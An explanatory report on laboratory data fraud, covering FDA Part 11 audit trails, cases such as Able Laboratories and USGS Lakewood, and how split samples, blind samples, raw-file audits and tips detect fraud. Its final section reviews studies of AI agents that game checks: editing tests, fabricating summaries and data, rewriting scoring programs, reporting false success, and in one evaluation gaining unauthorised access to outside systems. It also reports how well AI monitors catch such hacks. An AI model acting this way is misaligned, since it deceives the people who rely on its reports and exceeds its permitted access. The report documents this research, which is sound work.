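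Detailed guidance came much later. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, issued its first version in 2015, and the World Health Organization (WHO) followed in 2016. According to Unger, in *FDA's New Data Integrity Guidance*, the FDA had been enforcing data integrity since the early 2000s but was "late to the game" in publishing guidance. The agency finished its guidance in December 2018. McDowall (2025), in *Able Laboratories Fraud Case*, thinks WHO's 2016 document still explains ALCOA+ better than any other regulator's guidance, and better than WHO's own replacement for it.

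### What Part 11 requires

Part 11, which took effect in August 1997, sets the conditions under which the FDA will treat electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper ones. The current text is in the government's online edition, eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997).

A laboratory must first validate its system by showing that it works accurately and reliably and can reveal altered records. Only authorised people may use the system, and authority checks must limit what each of them can do. For example, the software might let an analyst integrate a peak but not delete a run. Where appropriate, the system must also enforce the order of steps, for instance by preventing anyone from calculating sample results until the suitability test has passed.

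Part 11 requires a secure, time-stamped, computer-generated audit trail that independently records when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure what was there before. The laboratory must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and show it to the FDA on request. Part 11 does not require the operator to give a reason for a change or anyone at the company to read the trail.

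An electronic signature must belong to one person, and the company may never reassign it. Unless it uses biometrics, it needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password, and the company must manage it so that nobody else can use it without an accomplice. The signed record shows the signer's name, the time, and whether the signature means authorship, review or approval. The company must also link the signature to its record so that nobody can copy it to another record by ordinary means.

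### Narrower enforcement from 2003

Companies complained that Part 11 would cost far more than the FDA had expected and would discourage them from using new technology. In response, the FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (August 2003) announced that the agency did not intend to enforce the regulation's requirements for validation, audit trails, record retention and copying while it reconsidered them. The agency would still enforce the limits on access, the authority checks and the rules on signatures, as well as the older manufacturing rules, which require complete laboratory records whether or not Part 11 applies.

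The FDA also narrowed the scope of Part 11. If a company printed its electronic records and relied on the paper, Part 11 would generally not apply, though the FDA might decide that it did if staff worked from the electronic version in practice. This makes sense for a typed procedure, which has the same content on paper as on screen. But a printed chromatogram shows only one integration of one injection, and any others stay in the computer.

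The FDA said in 2003 that it expected to revise Part 11. As of August 2026, the provisions on system controls still had their 1997 wording, and most of the amendments since then had exempted records about food.

Record controls have failed in three ways. Some laboratories had no control at the point where someone cheated. Some had one but left it switched off, or let the people it was supposed to constrain change its settings. In others, the control recorded everything but nobody reviewed the records.

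### An audit trail that nobody read: Able Laboratories

Able Laboratories made generic drugs in New Jersey, including heart medicines and painkillers. Its net sales nearly doubled between 2002 and 2004, to $103 million, according to a Securities and Exchange Commission complaint (SEC, 2007). Able attributed most of the growth to new products that the FDA had approved, and each approval depended partly on the company's test data.

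The FDA inspected Able seven times before approving its products and found no falsification (McDowall, 2019, *Do You Understand the FDA's Updated Approach to Pre-Approval Inspections?*). The inspectors had concentrated on paper printouts. Then someone in the quality-control laboratory reported the falsification to the local FDA office. Inspectors arrived on 2 May 2005, spent 29 days at the company over the next two months and compared the printouts with the electronic data.

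They found that analysts routinely resampled, reinjected or reprocessed samples that had failed, then reported only the passing results. The Form 483, FDA (2005), lists dozens of examples, including these:

| Product and test | Original result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Atenolol (heart drug): amount dissolved from one tablet, limit at least 85% | 30.9% | 102.8% |
| Nitroglycerin (heart drug): amount of active ingredient | 75.8% | 101.5% |
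| Propoxyphene (painkiller): amount at one point in the powder blend | 238.5% | 103.2% |
| Prochlorperazine (nausea drug): unknown impurity, limit 0.2% | 0.56% | 0.14% |
| Methylphenidate, slow-release (attention-deficit drug): amount dissolved in one hour | 49.0% | 43.3% |

The methylphenidate result went down because a slow-release tablet can fail by dissolving too quickly.

The form describes several ways of getting a passing result. In one assay of propoxyphene tablets, the analyst kept changing the sample weight in the software until the result rose from 89.9 percent to a passing 95.9 percent. If the analyst changed nothing else, a true weight of 200.0 mg would have had to be entered as 187.5 mg. In a test of dose uniformity in codeine tablets, the analyst changed the processing method until the relative standard deviation fell from 8.3 to 5.5 percent. The limit was 6.0 percent, according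 to LCGC Europe's *How Able Are You?* (2007). Someone also cut and pasted the headings on chromatograms so that a reviewer would think the injections were in sequence.

Such methods can't easily explain the largest changes, since no plausible baseline would turn 30.9 percent into 102.8. But the inspectors also found that analysts and supervisors had swapped vials, which could produce almost any result. The inspectors did not specify on the form which method the staff used for the atenolol.

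The FDA also let Able do less testing because of the false data. In March 2004 the company asked to stop checking whether the powder for its propoxyphene tablets was evenly mixed. It left the failures of 12 batches out of its application, including the batch that had measured 238.5 percent at one point. The FDA approved the request that September.

Able suspended all shipments on 19 May 2005, while the inspectors were still there, and its share price fell 75 percent in a day. It recalled every product, 3,184 batches in all, and filed for bankruptcy in July.

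Guilty pleas later established that the falsification was a crime. Shashikant Shah, the vice president responsible for quality, who supervised up to 100 people, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that lasted from about 1999 to May 2005. According to the FDA's *Shashikant Shah* (2012), an order barring him from working for drug companies for five years, he supervised the falsification of test data for several products and directed false entries in chemists' notebooks for a lithium drug that the FDA then approved.

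In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Dilip Patel*, prosecutors alleged that Shah told Patel, a supervisor under him, to have the methylphenidate results falsified in late 2004, and that Patel passed the order to a chemist. Jose Concepcion, another supervisor, had falsified stability data for propoxyphene himself in December 2001, according to the Department's *United States of America v. Jose Concepcion*. By August 2007, six managers had pleaded guilty. Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reported that they described a "secret project" directed from the top of the company.

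The SEC alleged that Shah made $909,000 by exercising stock options and selling the shares while he knew about the falsified tests, a larger and more direct gain than the few hours an analyst might save by faking a test. McDowall summarises the company's approach to quality for other employees as "each batch will pass—or you're fired". He cites no document for this, but it fits the managers' pleas.

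The chromatography data system (CDS) kept the evidence throughout. Its audit trail was on from installation, and nobody could turn it off. The system also stored every result separately, so if an analyst reprocessed a run three times, the database held three results and an audit-trail entry for each. The inspectors did not have to guess which settings the analyst had tried. LCGC Europe notes the irony that features meant to help laboratories comply with the rules helped the FDA's inspectors instead.

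Able's quality department had never reviewed the audit trail. *How Able Are You?* describes a wider reluctance among quality staff, who preferred paper to records that seemed to disappear into a database. Many audit trails looked like gibberish to anyone who did not know the software well. Able's system could have highlighted human interventions if a trained administrator had set it up to.

Even so, better training would probably not have stopped the fraud. Shah ran both the laboratory and the department meant to check it, so an honest reviewer who found the altered weights would have reported them to one of the people responsible for the fraud. The evidence became useful only when an employee went outside the company.

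### Who has to read the trail, and when

The FDA took two lessons from Able, one for companies and one for its own inspectors.

The US current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) rules never mention audit trails, but they require a second person to review a laboratory's original records for accuracy and completeness. Beginning with Able, the FDA has read that requirement to include electronic records and their audit-trail entries. McDowall calls the Able form the first citation to demand such a review. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) later recommended that whoever reviews a record also review the audit trail of changes to it, on the same schedule. For a test that decides whether a company can sell a batch, the reviewer should check the audit trail before the batch is released.

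The FDA also rewrote its instructions for pre-approval inspections of drugs in 2010. The new version took full effect in 2012, after the agency had trained its inspectors to examine electronic systems. The latest edition, FDA (2026), distinguishes two kinds of integrity. A submitted result has factual integrity if it comes directly from an original record, such as a chromatogram whose peak area gives the reported value. Contextual integrity depends on the surrounding records, such as a full sequence of injections with no failing results among them. Comparing Able's reported results with its printouts tests only factual integrity, because someone who reprocesses a run until it passes can still produce a genuine printout of the last attempt.

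### Controls that analysts could switch off: Adamson Analytical

Adamson Analytical Laboratories, in Corona, California, tested drugs for other companies. When the FDA inspected it in March 2021, the analysts who used its gas chromatographs had administrator rights to the software. They could delete runs, change methods and turn the audit trail on and off, according to the FDA's warning letter, *Adamson Analytical Laboratories, Inc* (2021).

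From at least April 2018 until February 2021, the laboratory's gas and liquid chromatographs ran without audit trails. Staff switched the trails on three weeks before the inspection began, without any written procedure for using them. The laboratory also used spreadsheets with unvalidated formulas in tests of how well a product kills microbes. Some of the spreadsheets calculated negative reductions, which would mean the microbes had multiplied.

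In August 2016, the FDA had sent Adamson a warning letter about a similar violation, and the managers at the time had promised specific corrections. The company changed hands in April 2018. After the 2021 inspection, the new managers promised to take administrator rights away from the analysts, but the documents they sent showed that users still had them. They also offered to review a subset of the audit trails. The FDA rejected this because its rules require reviewing the data, including audit trails, before releasing a batch.

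The FDA did not allege that anyone at Adamson had deleted or altered a result. But the laboratory could not use an audit trail to show that nobody had, and its clients had relied on its results for almost three years. At Able, where the fraud was far worse, investigators could at least recover the original results.

The letter cites the older manufacturing rules for the uncontrolled access, the missing procedures and the review before release, and never mentions Part 11. This is consistent with the FDA's position in 2003, and it means a company gains little by arguing that Part 11 does not cover its records.

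Laboratories were still failing in this way twenty years after Able. McDowall cites warning letters that the FDA sent to International Laboratories Corporation and Mentha & Allied Products in March and April 2025. Between them, the letters covered managers' responsibility for falsified data and analysts who could delete records, manipulate data and "time travel", as he calls it, presumably by changing a computer's clock.

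Taking these powers away from analysts does not always solve the problem. McDowall warns that some files have disappeared because an analyst asked the IT help desk to delete them, and the IT staff may not have known that regulations protected the data. FDA inspectors have started to check help-desk requests.

### Gaps where no control applied

An audit trail covers only the events its designers chose to record. Ofni Systems' *Failure to record in audit trail* excerpts an FDA letter about a January 2006 test of whether capsules held a uniform dose. The run ended early, after the first two capsules had failed. This did not appear in the audit trail, and the analyst neither printed the results nor wrote them in the notebook.

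An analyst can also bypass the CDS. Many chromatographs have their own control panels, and McDowall describes people using them to inject a sample by hand and see whether it will pass. The CDS then has no file of the injection to protect, so strict access rights and a permanent audit trail don't help.

The remedy depends on the kind of failure. Buying software with an audit trail fixes an absent control, but it would not have helped Able, which already had an excellent audit trail. Able needed someone who did not report to Shah to read it, while Adamson needed an administrator with no stake in the test results.

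### What a faithful record leaves out

Suppose an analyst integrates a small impurity peak on a drifting signal. One reasonable baseline gives 0.12 percent, which fails, and another gives 0.10 percent, which passes. The analyst tries both, chooses 0.10 percent because the batch is urgent, and records the reason as "better fit to drift". The software keeps both versions with the analyst's name and the time, and a reviewer can open them years later.

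That record is attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, complete, consistent, enduring and available. Only its accuracy is in doubt. The usual control for accuracy is validation, which shows that the software calculates correctly, but the software will correctly calculate the area above either baseline. To object, a reviewer has to know enough chemistry to prefer the other baseline, or suspect that the analyst would have chosen differently if the results had been reversed.

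Part 11's stated aims for records are authenticity, integrity and, where appropriate, confidentiality. It was not meant to settle whether a test is scientifically sound, which is a matter for the manufacturing rules and for people who understand the test. But without the record, the reviewer would not know that a second baseline existed.

Record rules are weakest before the instrument produces any data, when an overfilled flask or a skipped shaking step leaves no electronic trace. The vials at Able are a more troubling example because the chromatography data system was running at the time. It stored the true signal from each vial under the name the analyst had typed, and no audit trail could show that the liquid came from a different tablet.

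Some evidence may survive outside the software. The FDA tells its inspectors that unexplained losses of ingredients can cast doubt on a company's data. McDowall suggests laboratories assess the risk of each manual preparation and decide whether a second person should watch it. That would make it harder for an analyst to cheat alone, but at Able the second person might have been one of the supervisors substituting results.

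## How laboratory fraud is detected

Testing the same batches at a second laboratory would probably have revealed the swapped vials at Able. Detection methods rely on different kinds of evidence, so each misses different kinds of fraud.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Split sample, divided between two laboratories | A large error in the result, whatever caused it | Small alterations, and anything done before someone divided the sample |
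| Blind sample, with known content and a routine label | The size of an error, because the sender knows the right answer | Fraud on real samples, if the staff recognise the test |
| Re-analysis of raw instrument files | Redrawn baselines, dropped standards, unreported runs | Swapped vials, skipped preparation, deleted files |
| Statistical screening | Patterns across many results | One-off alterations, and the reason for a pattern |
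| Announced inspection | Missing equipment, untrained staff, poor records | Whatever the staff can hide or tidy up in time |
| Tip from a colleague | Instructions, intent, practices that nobody wrote down | Fraud by someone who works alone |

### A solvent that was not in the groundwater

A freight train carrying chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. EPA's contractor there, Tetra Tech, used the laboratory ALS Houston to test groundwater, and other laboratories tested portions of the same samples. In September 2025, EPA noticed that ALS was finding 2-butoxyethanol, a solvent used in paints and household cleaners, and the other laboratories were not, according to EPA (2026).

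The agency held back all of ALS's data and told Tetra Tech to recheck the results from August to October. More discrepancies turned up, so EPA sent samples to one of its own laboratories in December and January. The laboratory found no 2-butoxyethanol. In February 2026 Tetra Tech reported that ALS had altered measurements and had dismissed two analysts for failing to follow its procedures. EPA rejected ALS's data and referred the matter to its Inspector General. The agency said it had not used the falsified results for any decision about health, safety, cleanup or enforcement.

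The split samples showed that the laboratories' results differed, but not which laboratory was wrong or why. EPA was not neutral, since it oversees the cleanup and would rather find clean water. The January retests are also weak evidence by themselves, because a chemical can break down in a bottle over several months. But the first mismatch came from other laboratories, and the contractor acted against its own interest by reporting that measurements had been altered.

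The false data at ALS showed a chemical that wasn't there, so a reviewer looking only for suspiciously clean results would have missed the fraud. EPA has not explained what the analysts altered or what they hoped to gain. They may have tampered with a blank. If the laboratory's equipment is contaminated, the blank will show a peak and fail. An analyst who shaves that peak avoids the delay this causes, but the contamination then appears to have come from the well.

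The Inspector General appears to have published no finding about ALS as of early December 2026. Residents and Vice President JD Vance had asked for a review of EPA's wider response to the derailment, and the office took one on in October, according to Scripps News' *EPA response to 2023 Ohio train derailment will be investigated* (2026).

### How many samples to split

Splitting every sample would double the cost of testing, so a client usually splits a few. Suppose it splits a random 5 percent, and the laboratory falsifies 40 samples. Each falsified sample has a 95 percent chance of escaping, so

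P(at least one falsified sample is split) = 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

The 87 percent figure is the chance of catching the laboratory only if two assumptions hold. First, the laboratory cannot tell which samples the client has split. Otherwise, it would test those honestly and falsify the rest. Second, someone recognises a mismatch as a sign of trouble. If a reviewer recognises a mismatch with probability d, the chance of detecting at least one of k falsified samples is 1 − (1 − 0.05d)ᵏ.

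| Falsified samples | Reviewer recognises every mismatch | Reviewer recognises half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 40 | 87% | 64% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% |

Random splitting therefore catches habitual fraud but often misses occasional fraud. The client would need to split about a third of all samples to have an 87 percent chance of catching a laboratory that falsified only five.

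A mismatch is hardest to recognise when the alteration is small. Cutting a benzene peak by 6 percent brought the failing well in the first section under its limit, but two honest laboratories can easily differ by more than that. If their results for the same water differ with a standard deviation of 15 percent, one split sample provides almost no evidence of a 6 percent cut. Over 25 split samples, the average difference has a standard error of 3 percent, so a laboratory that always reads 6 percent low starts to become noticeable. It could still be honest, since its calibration standard may be slightly more concentrated than labelled. And if a laboratory lowers only the few results that narrowly fail, the average will hardly change.

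### Known samples and old suspicions at Lakewood

The sender prepares a blind sample to a known concentration, so there is no dispute over which laboratory is right. Ordinary proficiency tests are weaker because the laboratory knows it is being tested, even though it doesn't know what the sample contains. It can assign its best analyst, run extra checks or compare answers with another laboratory first. Four of the five experts who advised the EPA Office of Inspector General thought these tests could be more effective. A double-blind sample is labeled and packaged like a routine one, so the staff have no reason to treat it differently.

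The US Geological Survey (USGS) had an Energy Geochemistry Laboratory in Lakewood, Colorado, that analysed coal, rock and water for the agency's scientists. From 1996 to 2008 a worker there improperly adjusted raw data and failed to retest samples as required, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Energy Resources Program, U.S. Geological Survey* (2015). In 2004 a fellow researcher examined some of the results and found that they made no sense. Other scientists sent in blind samples, and the laboratory returned wrong results. Managers opened an investigation, but the worker resigned before it finished.

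In an official comparison made during the same years, the laboratory ranked in the top two for trace elements. *Performance Audit of the U.S. Geological Survey, Energy Resource Program* (Luppens, Janke and colleagues, 2007) compared it with others around the world between 2003 and 2005, partly by its results on a set of samples known as CANSPEX. Staff may have taken more care over the CANSPEX samples if they could recognise them. The laboratory may also have been good at much of its work, since the later review found serious errors in 25 to 30 percent of samples, not all of them.

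USGS concluded that the chemist who ran the laboratory's mass spectrometer from 2008 also intentionally changed its results and failed to preserve data. Managers discovered this in October 2014. But employees had suspected problems with the laboratory's quality for many years, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Scientific Integrity Incident at USGS Energy Geochemistry Laboratory* (2016). They told the inspectors that they distrusted the laboratory and preferred to send their samples elsewhere.

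USGS accounts reflected scientists' distrust of the agency's Lakewood laboratory. From 2008, USGS paid $656,100 to commercial laboratories, which its scientists often used instead of their own. Some of this was due to delays, as Lakewood often took six months over work that normally takes about 30 days. Employees also doubted the quality of the laboratory's work, though that is not the same as suspecting fraud. Still, managers could have asked why scientists were avoiding a free in-house service and then submitted a few blind samples, a method that had already exposed the previous worker's errors.

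The Inspector General listed 24 projects that the false data might have affected, with combined funding of about $108 million. USGS replied that the actual impact was smaller because most of the projects were still sound. The agency closed that part of the laboratory in February 2016.

U.S. Geological Survey's *Quality Assurance*, an archived web page, describes three tiers of quality checks at the laboratory, beginning with control samples that its own staff analysed. But Eos' *USGS Seeks to Contain Damage from Scientific Misconduct at Lab* reports that USGS found someone had altered data to correct for calibration failures and to improve the results for standard reference materials. The content of a reference material is known in advance, so an analyst who can tell which vial holds it knows what result to report. One USGS official said he could find no personal gain behind the changes,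 so a search for people with something to gain might not have found this chemist.

### Raw files

An auditor with the raw instrument files can redo the integration and calibration and check whether the reported result follows. Arizona did this in the early 2000s when it certified drinking-water laboratories. Using software that cost $15,000, its auditors found improper manual integrations and overwritten calibration curves that an audit by EPA's required methods would have missed. The state audited more than 140 laboratories and identified 20 cases that the EPA Office of Inspector General considered severe, some of them fraud. Other states had audited the same laboratories and reported only minor deficiencies.

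The comparison is unusually informative because the laboratories were the same and only the auditing differed. It does not isolate the effect of the software, though, because Arizona also trained its auditors and spent longer on the data. At the time, only six states reviewed electronic data.

Missing files can reveal fraud as clearly as altered ones. At one laboratory that Arizona audited, staff had not analysed 30 percent of the samples, so those samples had no instrument files. Arizona and Kentucky also compared the chemicals a laboratory had used with the number of tests it claimed to have run. Auditors cannot re-analyse results when a laboratory has lost the data for samples it did test. At Lakewood, USGS could not recheck some results because the raw mass spectrometer files were missing.

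### Results that are too good

Statistical screening looks for sets of results that honest work would be unlikely to produce. In 2002, investigators from EPA and the Department of Justice listed warning signs including data that are too consistent, implausible productivity and a long period without a failed quality check. If an honest laboratory fails 5 percent of its quality checks, the chance of 100 passes in a row is only 0.6 percent.

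Results that bunch at a limit are another sign of fraud, as in the Gujarat auditors' reports. Between March 2019 and June 2020, an analyst at a different USGS laboratory in Lakewood, the National Water Quality Laboratory, sometimes changed quality-control results from just outside their limits to just inside, which avoided retests and could produce such bunching. The falsification affected about 2,300 water samples, according to investigation records reported in *Faked test results reveal deeper issues at USGS lab* (Doyle, 2022). The analyst confessed after an official raised the matter, and blamed pressure to get results out quickly.

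Such a habit should leave too few results just outside the limit and too many just inside. But even honest results are more likely to fall just inside a limit than just outside, because most land near their target and they become rarer further away. Suppose a reviewer finds 60 results close to a limit, 45 of them inside it. If honest results were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 45 or more inside would be about 1 in 15,000. If 60 percent of honest results fall inside, the chance rises to about 1 in 90. A laboratory screening a hundred tests would then expect to see such a pattern about once by luck, so the reviewer needs a good idea of what honest data look like before accusing anyone.

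Bunching can also have an innocent cause outside the laboratory. A treatment plant that spends no more than it must on cleaning its wastewater will often discharge water just below its permit limit, and an honest laboratory will report results just below the limit. Screening is therefore best used to choose which laboratories' raw files to inspect.

### Inspections and tips

EPA treated its certification audits of drinking-water laboratories as tests of the best work a laboratory could do, not its everyday work. Most of the regional officials who answered the Inspector General's survey said that auditors did not look for fraud because doing so was outside the audit's scope. Audits under these rules were better at finding incompetence. When Kentucky's auditors began quizzing analysts on their methods, they found several who could not tell whether a sample contained coliform bacteria.

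Laboratories can falsify records before an audit they expect, and some continue during it. In one laboratory, Arizona found that someone had told an analyst to fill in old calibration dates while the auditors were in the building. In another, the director changed the times of analyses in data that the auditors had requested. An audit can also find many deficiencies and still miss fraud. Outside auditors identified 29 deficiencies at the Lakewood geochemistry laboratory in 2012, but a chemist there continued manipulating results for two more years.

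An inspector can sometimes detect fraud without knowing chemistry. The 2002 list has 73 entries, and its compilers thought that 29 of them might need no detailed technical knowledge to spot. These include a sample bottle that is still full after the laboratory has reported its result, and travel or charge-card records that place an analyst out of town on the day of a test.

The EPA Inspector General's laboratory fraud cases start with referrals from laboratory employees or from state and local inspectors. Colleagues know things that no instrument records, such as who gave an order, and an employee alerted the FDA to Able after seven inspections had found nothing. A tip can be mistaken or malicious, so somebody has to check it against files or samples. Tips also depend on a colleague being there to notice, and the analyst at the National Water Quality Laboratory was the only person running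 that line of tests.

Tips are of little use unless someone acts on them, as the years of distrust at Lakewood show. USGS began building an agency-wide quality system in 2018, after three incidents of misconduct in its laboratories. Federal auditors found in *USGS Scientific Integrity* (2024) that the laboratories still lacked sufficient controls to identify such problems.

### China's automatic air monitors

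All these methods check people who can still alter the data. China's government suspected local tampering with air pollution readings, so from 2014 it introduced automatic monitoring to take some of those people out of the process.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, just before and just after each city switched monitors. Cities switched on different days. The method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that actual pollution would not jump on the day a monitor changed. Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent at once and stayed higher, so the old reports had been about 26 percent below the new ones. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, presumably because they had learned how bad the air was.

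This is strong evidence that the earlier figures were too low. Tampering is probably the main reason, but manual measurement also allows honest errors, and automatic instruments may give different readings even when nobody cheats. In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in cities with dirtier air and in poorer cities. The first pattern fits tampering well, because officials in cities with dirtier air have more to hide, but instruments that read low in heavy pollution would also produce it. The link with income is harder to explain by the instruments alone, unless poorer cities had worse equipment.

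Automation protects a reading only during the steps the machine performs, so people can still tamper with what it measures. The 2002 list of warning signs includes a continuous monitor whose probe someone has placed in a container of still sample water. The monitor then accurately measures the water in the container instead of the water it is meant to monitor.

### The fraud that nobody has counted

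Known cases include only fraud that someone detected, so they do not show how common fraud is. They may also be unrepresentative, because long-running fraud is more likely to be discovered than a single incident. Kite reported, for example, that the falsification at Derek McCoy's wastewater laboratory in Texas had gone on for three years. A careful analyst who works alone and rarely cheats might never be caught.

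The number of cases found depends heavily on how hard people look. In 2005 the EPA Inspector General had 17 investigations involving drinking-water laboratories, out of roughly 6,000 certified laboratories, or 0.3 percent. Arizona's figure was 14 percent, but it includes severe bad practice that was not fraud, and neither figure comes from a random sample. Still, the fiftyfold gap suggests that a count of investigations is a poor measure of how common fraud is. The Inspector General's total caseload for laboratory fraud rose from 12 to 58 between 2000 and 2005. The office attributed a shift towards water cases to more referrals, so the growth may reflect more reporting as well as more fraud.

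The 2006 report said that no national study had measured the extent of the problem. EPA's Office of Water objected that, without a better estimate, it could not support spending more on the certification programme to address the weaknesses. That was a fair point about priorities, but the agency could not get a better estimate without searching for more cases.

Eight years later, EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Has Not Implemented Adequate Management Procedures* (2014) also found gaps in how EPA handled fraud it already knew about. The agency had no working process for telling users that data were fraudulent, assessing the possible harm and revisiting decisions based on the data. EPA had issued a policy in 2008 but never fully implemented it, and most regional staff who answered a survey didn't know a policy existed. The Inspector General's office warned that harm to health or the environment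 could therefore go undetected even after investigators had caught the laboratory.

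## What AI agents have done in comparable tasks

The record of what AI agents do is much shorter than the one regulators and courts have built over decades on human analysts. Nearly all of it comes from experiments published since 2025, in which researchers gave an agent a task and then reviewed what it had done. Most of these tasks are simulated and involve programming or statistics, not chemistry. A few studies put agents in charge of real instruments, but mainly tested whether the agents were competent.

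### Error, fabrication and gaming

An AI agent makes an error when it attempts a task and gets it wrong, for instance by writing code that crashes. It fabricates when it reports data that no measurement or calculation produced. It games a check when it passes without doing the work the check is meant to verify.

The same act can be both fabrication and specification gaming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) told agents to complete a set of tasks and save the answers. The file describing one task was empty, and the marking program checked only that each task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the marking program and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. The summary was fabricated, and submitting it was specification gaming because it met the check's requirements.

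The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can follow the right protocol, obtain a real measurement and still fabricate an explanation for it.

In one respect, it is easier to tell error from gaming in an AI agent than in a person such as Andrew Ecklund. Researchers can run the same agent hundreds of times and change one thing, such as which result earns the reward, to see whether its mistakes shift toward the rewarded result. This way, they also don't have to decide what the agent intended.

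### Exploiting the check

The invented summary comes from one of eight simulated settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built. In another, an agent has to record sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by including an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In two others, the agent has to write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which requires a wrong answer. Every leading model they tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often.

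To look for a cause, the researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. In all four pairs, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others. This is good evidence that this training contributes to gaming, but it doesn't show whether the training rewarded cheating directly or encouraged a style of reasoning that finds loopholes. When the researchers told agents to skip any task they could not do, gaming in the empty-file setting fell to 7 percent for Grok 4 and below 3 percent for the rest.

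Many of these experiments give the agent contradictory instructions, so it matters whether the agent has an honest way to respond. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 short programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. They told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told them that a task would be accepted when all its tests passed. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or added a special case to satisfy the contradictory one. In 600 episodes, two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 percent of its episodes, a Qwen model in 69 percent and a DeepSeek model in 65 percent. Ozer and Nti then added one sentence to the instructions, giving the specification priority over a conflicting test. No model cheated in 280 further episodes with seven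 models.

Much of the cheating was therefore probably a way of resolving unclear instructions, but that doesn't excuse the failure to report it. The three models that cheated recognised the contradiction 95 percent of the time in their reasoning but clearly disclosed it only 27 percent of the time. Neither telling agents that a human auditor would review every change nor putting them under pressure, such as a threat of shutdown, had a significant effect after statistical correction. A model's statements about cheating were also a poor guide to its behaviour. GPT-5.6 had never endorsed a shortcut when Ozer and Nti asked it about workplace dilemmas.

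Ozer and Nti later gave the original 20 tasks to two more models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3. One cheated in 69 percent of its episodes and the other in all of them. Across all the models tested, cheating rates on these tasks ranged from zero to 100 percent, so a single rate for "AI agents" would mean very little.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 that could read and modify the program that scored them as they worked on 13 long machine-learning research tasks. The paper catalogues hacks that closely resemble the laboratory cases, such as writing a results file that reports a perfect score, editing the scoring program to keep the best run instead of the average, and leaving unfavourable results out of the total.

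The researchers found 41 runs with natural hacks and inserted artificial hacks into another 128 to get a wider range. These runs can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat, because the researchers selected ones that contained hacks. Agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. The researchers then asked AI monitors to identify the hacking commands. The median run had 264 commands, only one of them a hack. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73 percent of the hacking commands in an average run, and about 30 percent of the commands it flagged were not hacks.

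Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found gaming by accident in *CausalGame*, where AI agents design drones for a simulated mission, send out small batches and try to work out what destroys them. Some of the agents' reports seemed suspiciously well informed, and the researchers discovered that the simulator was revealing the scenario's hidden name, which hinted at the trap in it. Reports from the thirteen affected models repeated the name in 20 percent (Grok-4.20) to 62 percent (GLM-5.1) of trials. On those trials, the leak raised the drones' survival rate by an average of 18.5 percentage points.

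Reading a name that the software returns is hardly misconduct, and an agent that repeats the name in its report has not hidden it. The leak is more like a flaw in a proficiency test, such as a reference sample that the analyst can recognise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went further by listing the simulator's functions and calling administrative ones that returned the true settings. In some sessions it also tried to reset the game after a failed final test. In 39 sessions, agents declared success although the measured survival rate was well below the threshold. Chen and colleagues count this as hacking, but an agent that had misread the threshold could write the same report.

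At least one incident of this kind affected real systems. Ozer and Nti describe a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in which agents searching for ways to improve their scores reached the public internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Selecting the favourable result

An agent can also mislead by running several sound analyses and reporting only the most flattering one. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested for this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. Each system scores several candidate experiments and continues with the best one. It should judge them on training and validation data and save the test data for a final check.

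The researchers took sets of five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result. A system that ignored the test scores would have kept choosing the same candidate.

| Candidate chosen, by training and validation results | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
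|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst of five | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores clearly influenced both systems, and influenced The AI Scientist v2 more strongly. This happened because both systems are designed to pass the test results to the component that makes the selection. Their developers could have withheld the results from that component.

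Both systems also changed the data. In one experiment, the researchers reversed a fifth of the test labels at random, so even a perfect method could score only 80 percent accuracy. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100 percent in two runs. It often used only part of the supplied data or generated a new data set, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its runs, and in one of them it logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. If readers take invented data for real, it is fabrication even when the agent generated it only to save time.

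Some odd choices looked more like error. When Luo and colleagues offered two equally good measures of accuracy, neither system consistently reported the more flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order of the instructions. When one of the measures was listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not that measure gave the better score. The researchers also used an AI checker to look for problems in the systems' work, some of them planted. The checker was right 51 percent of the time when given only the finished paper, and 74 percent when also given the logs and code.

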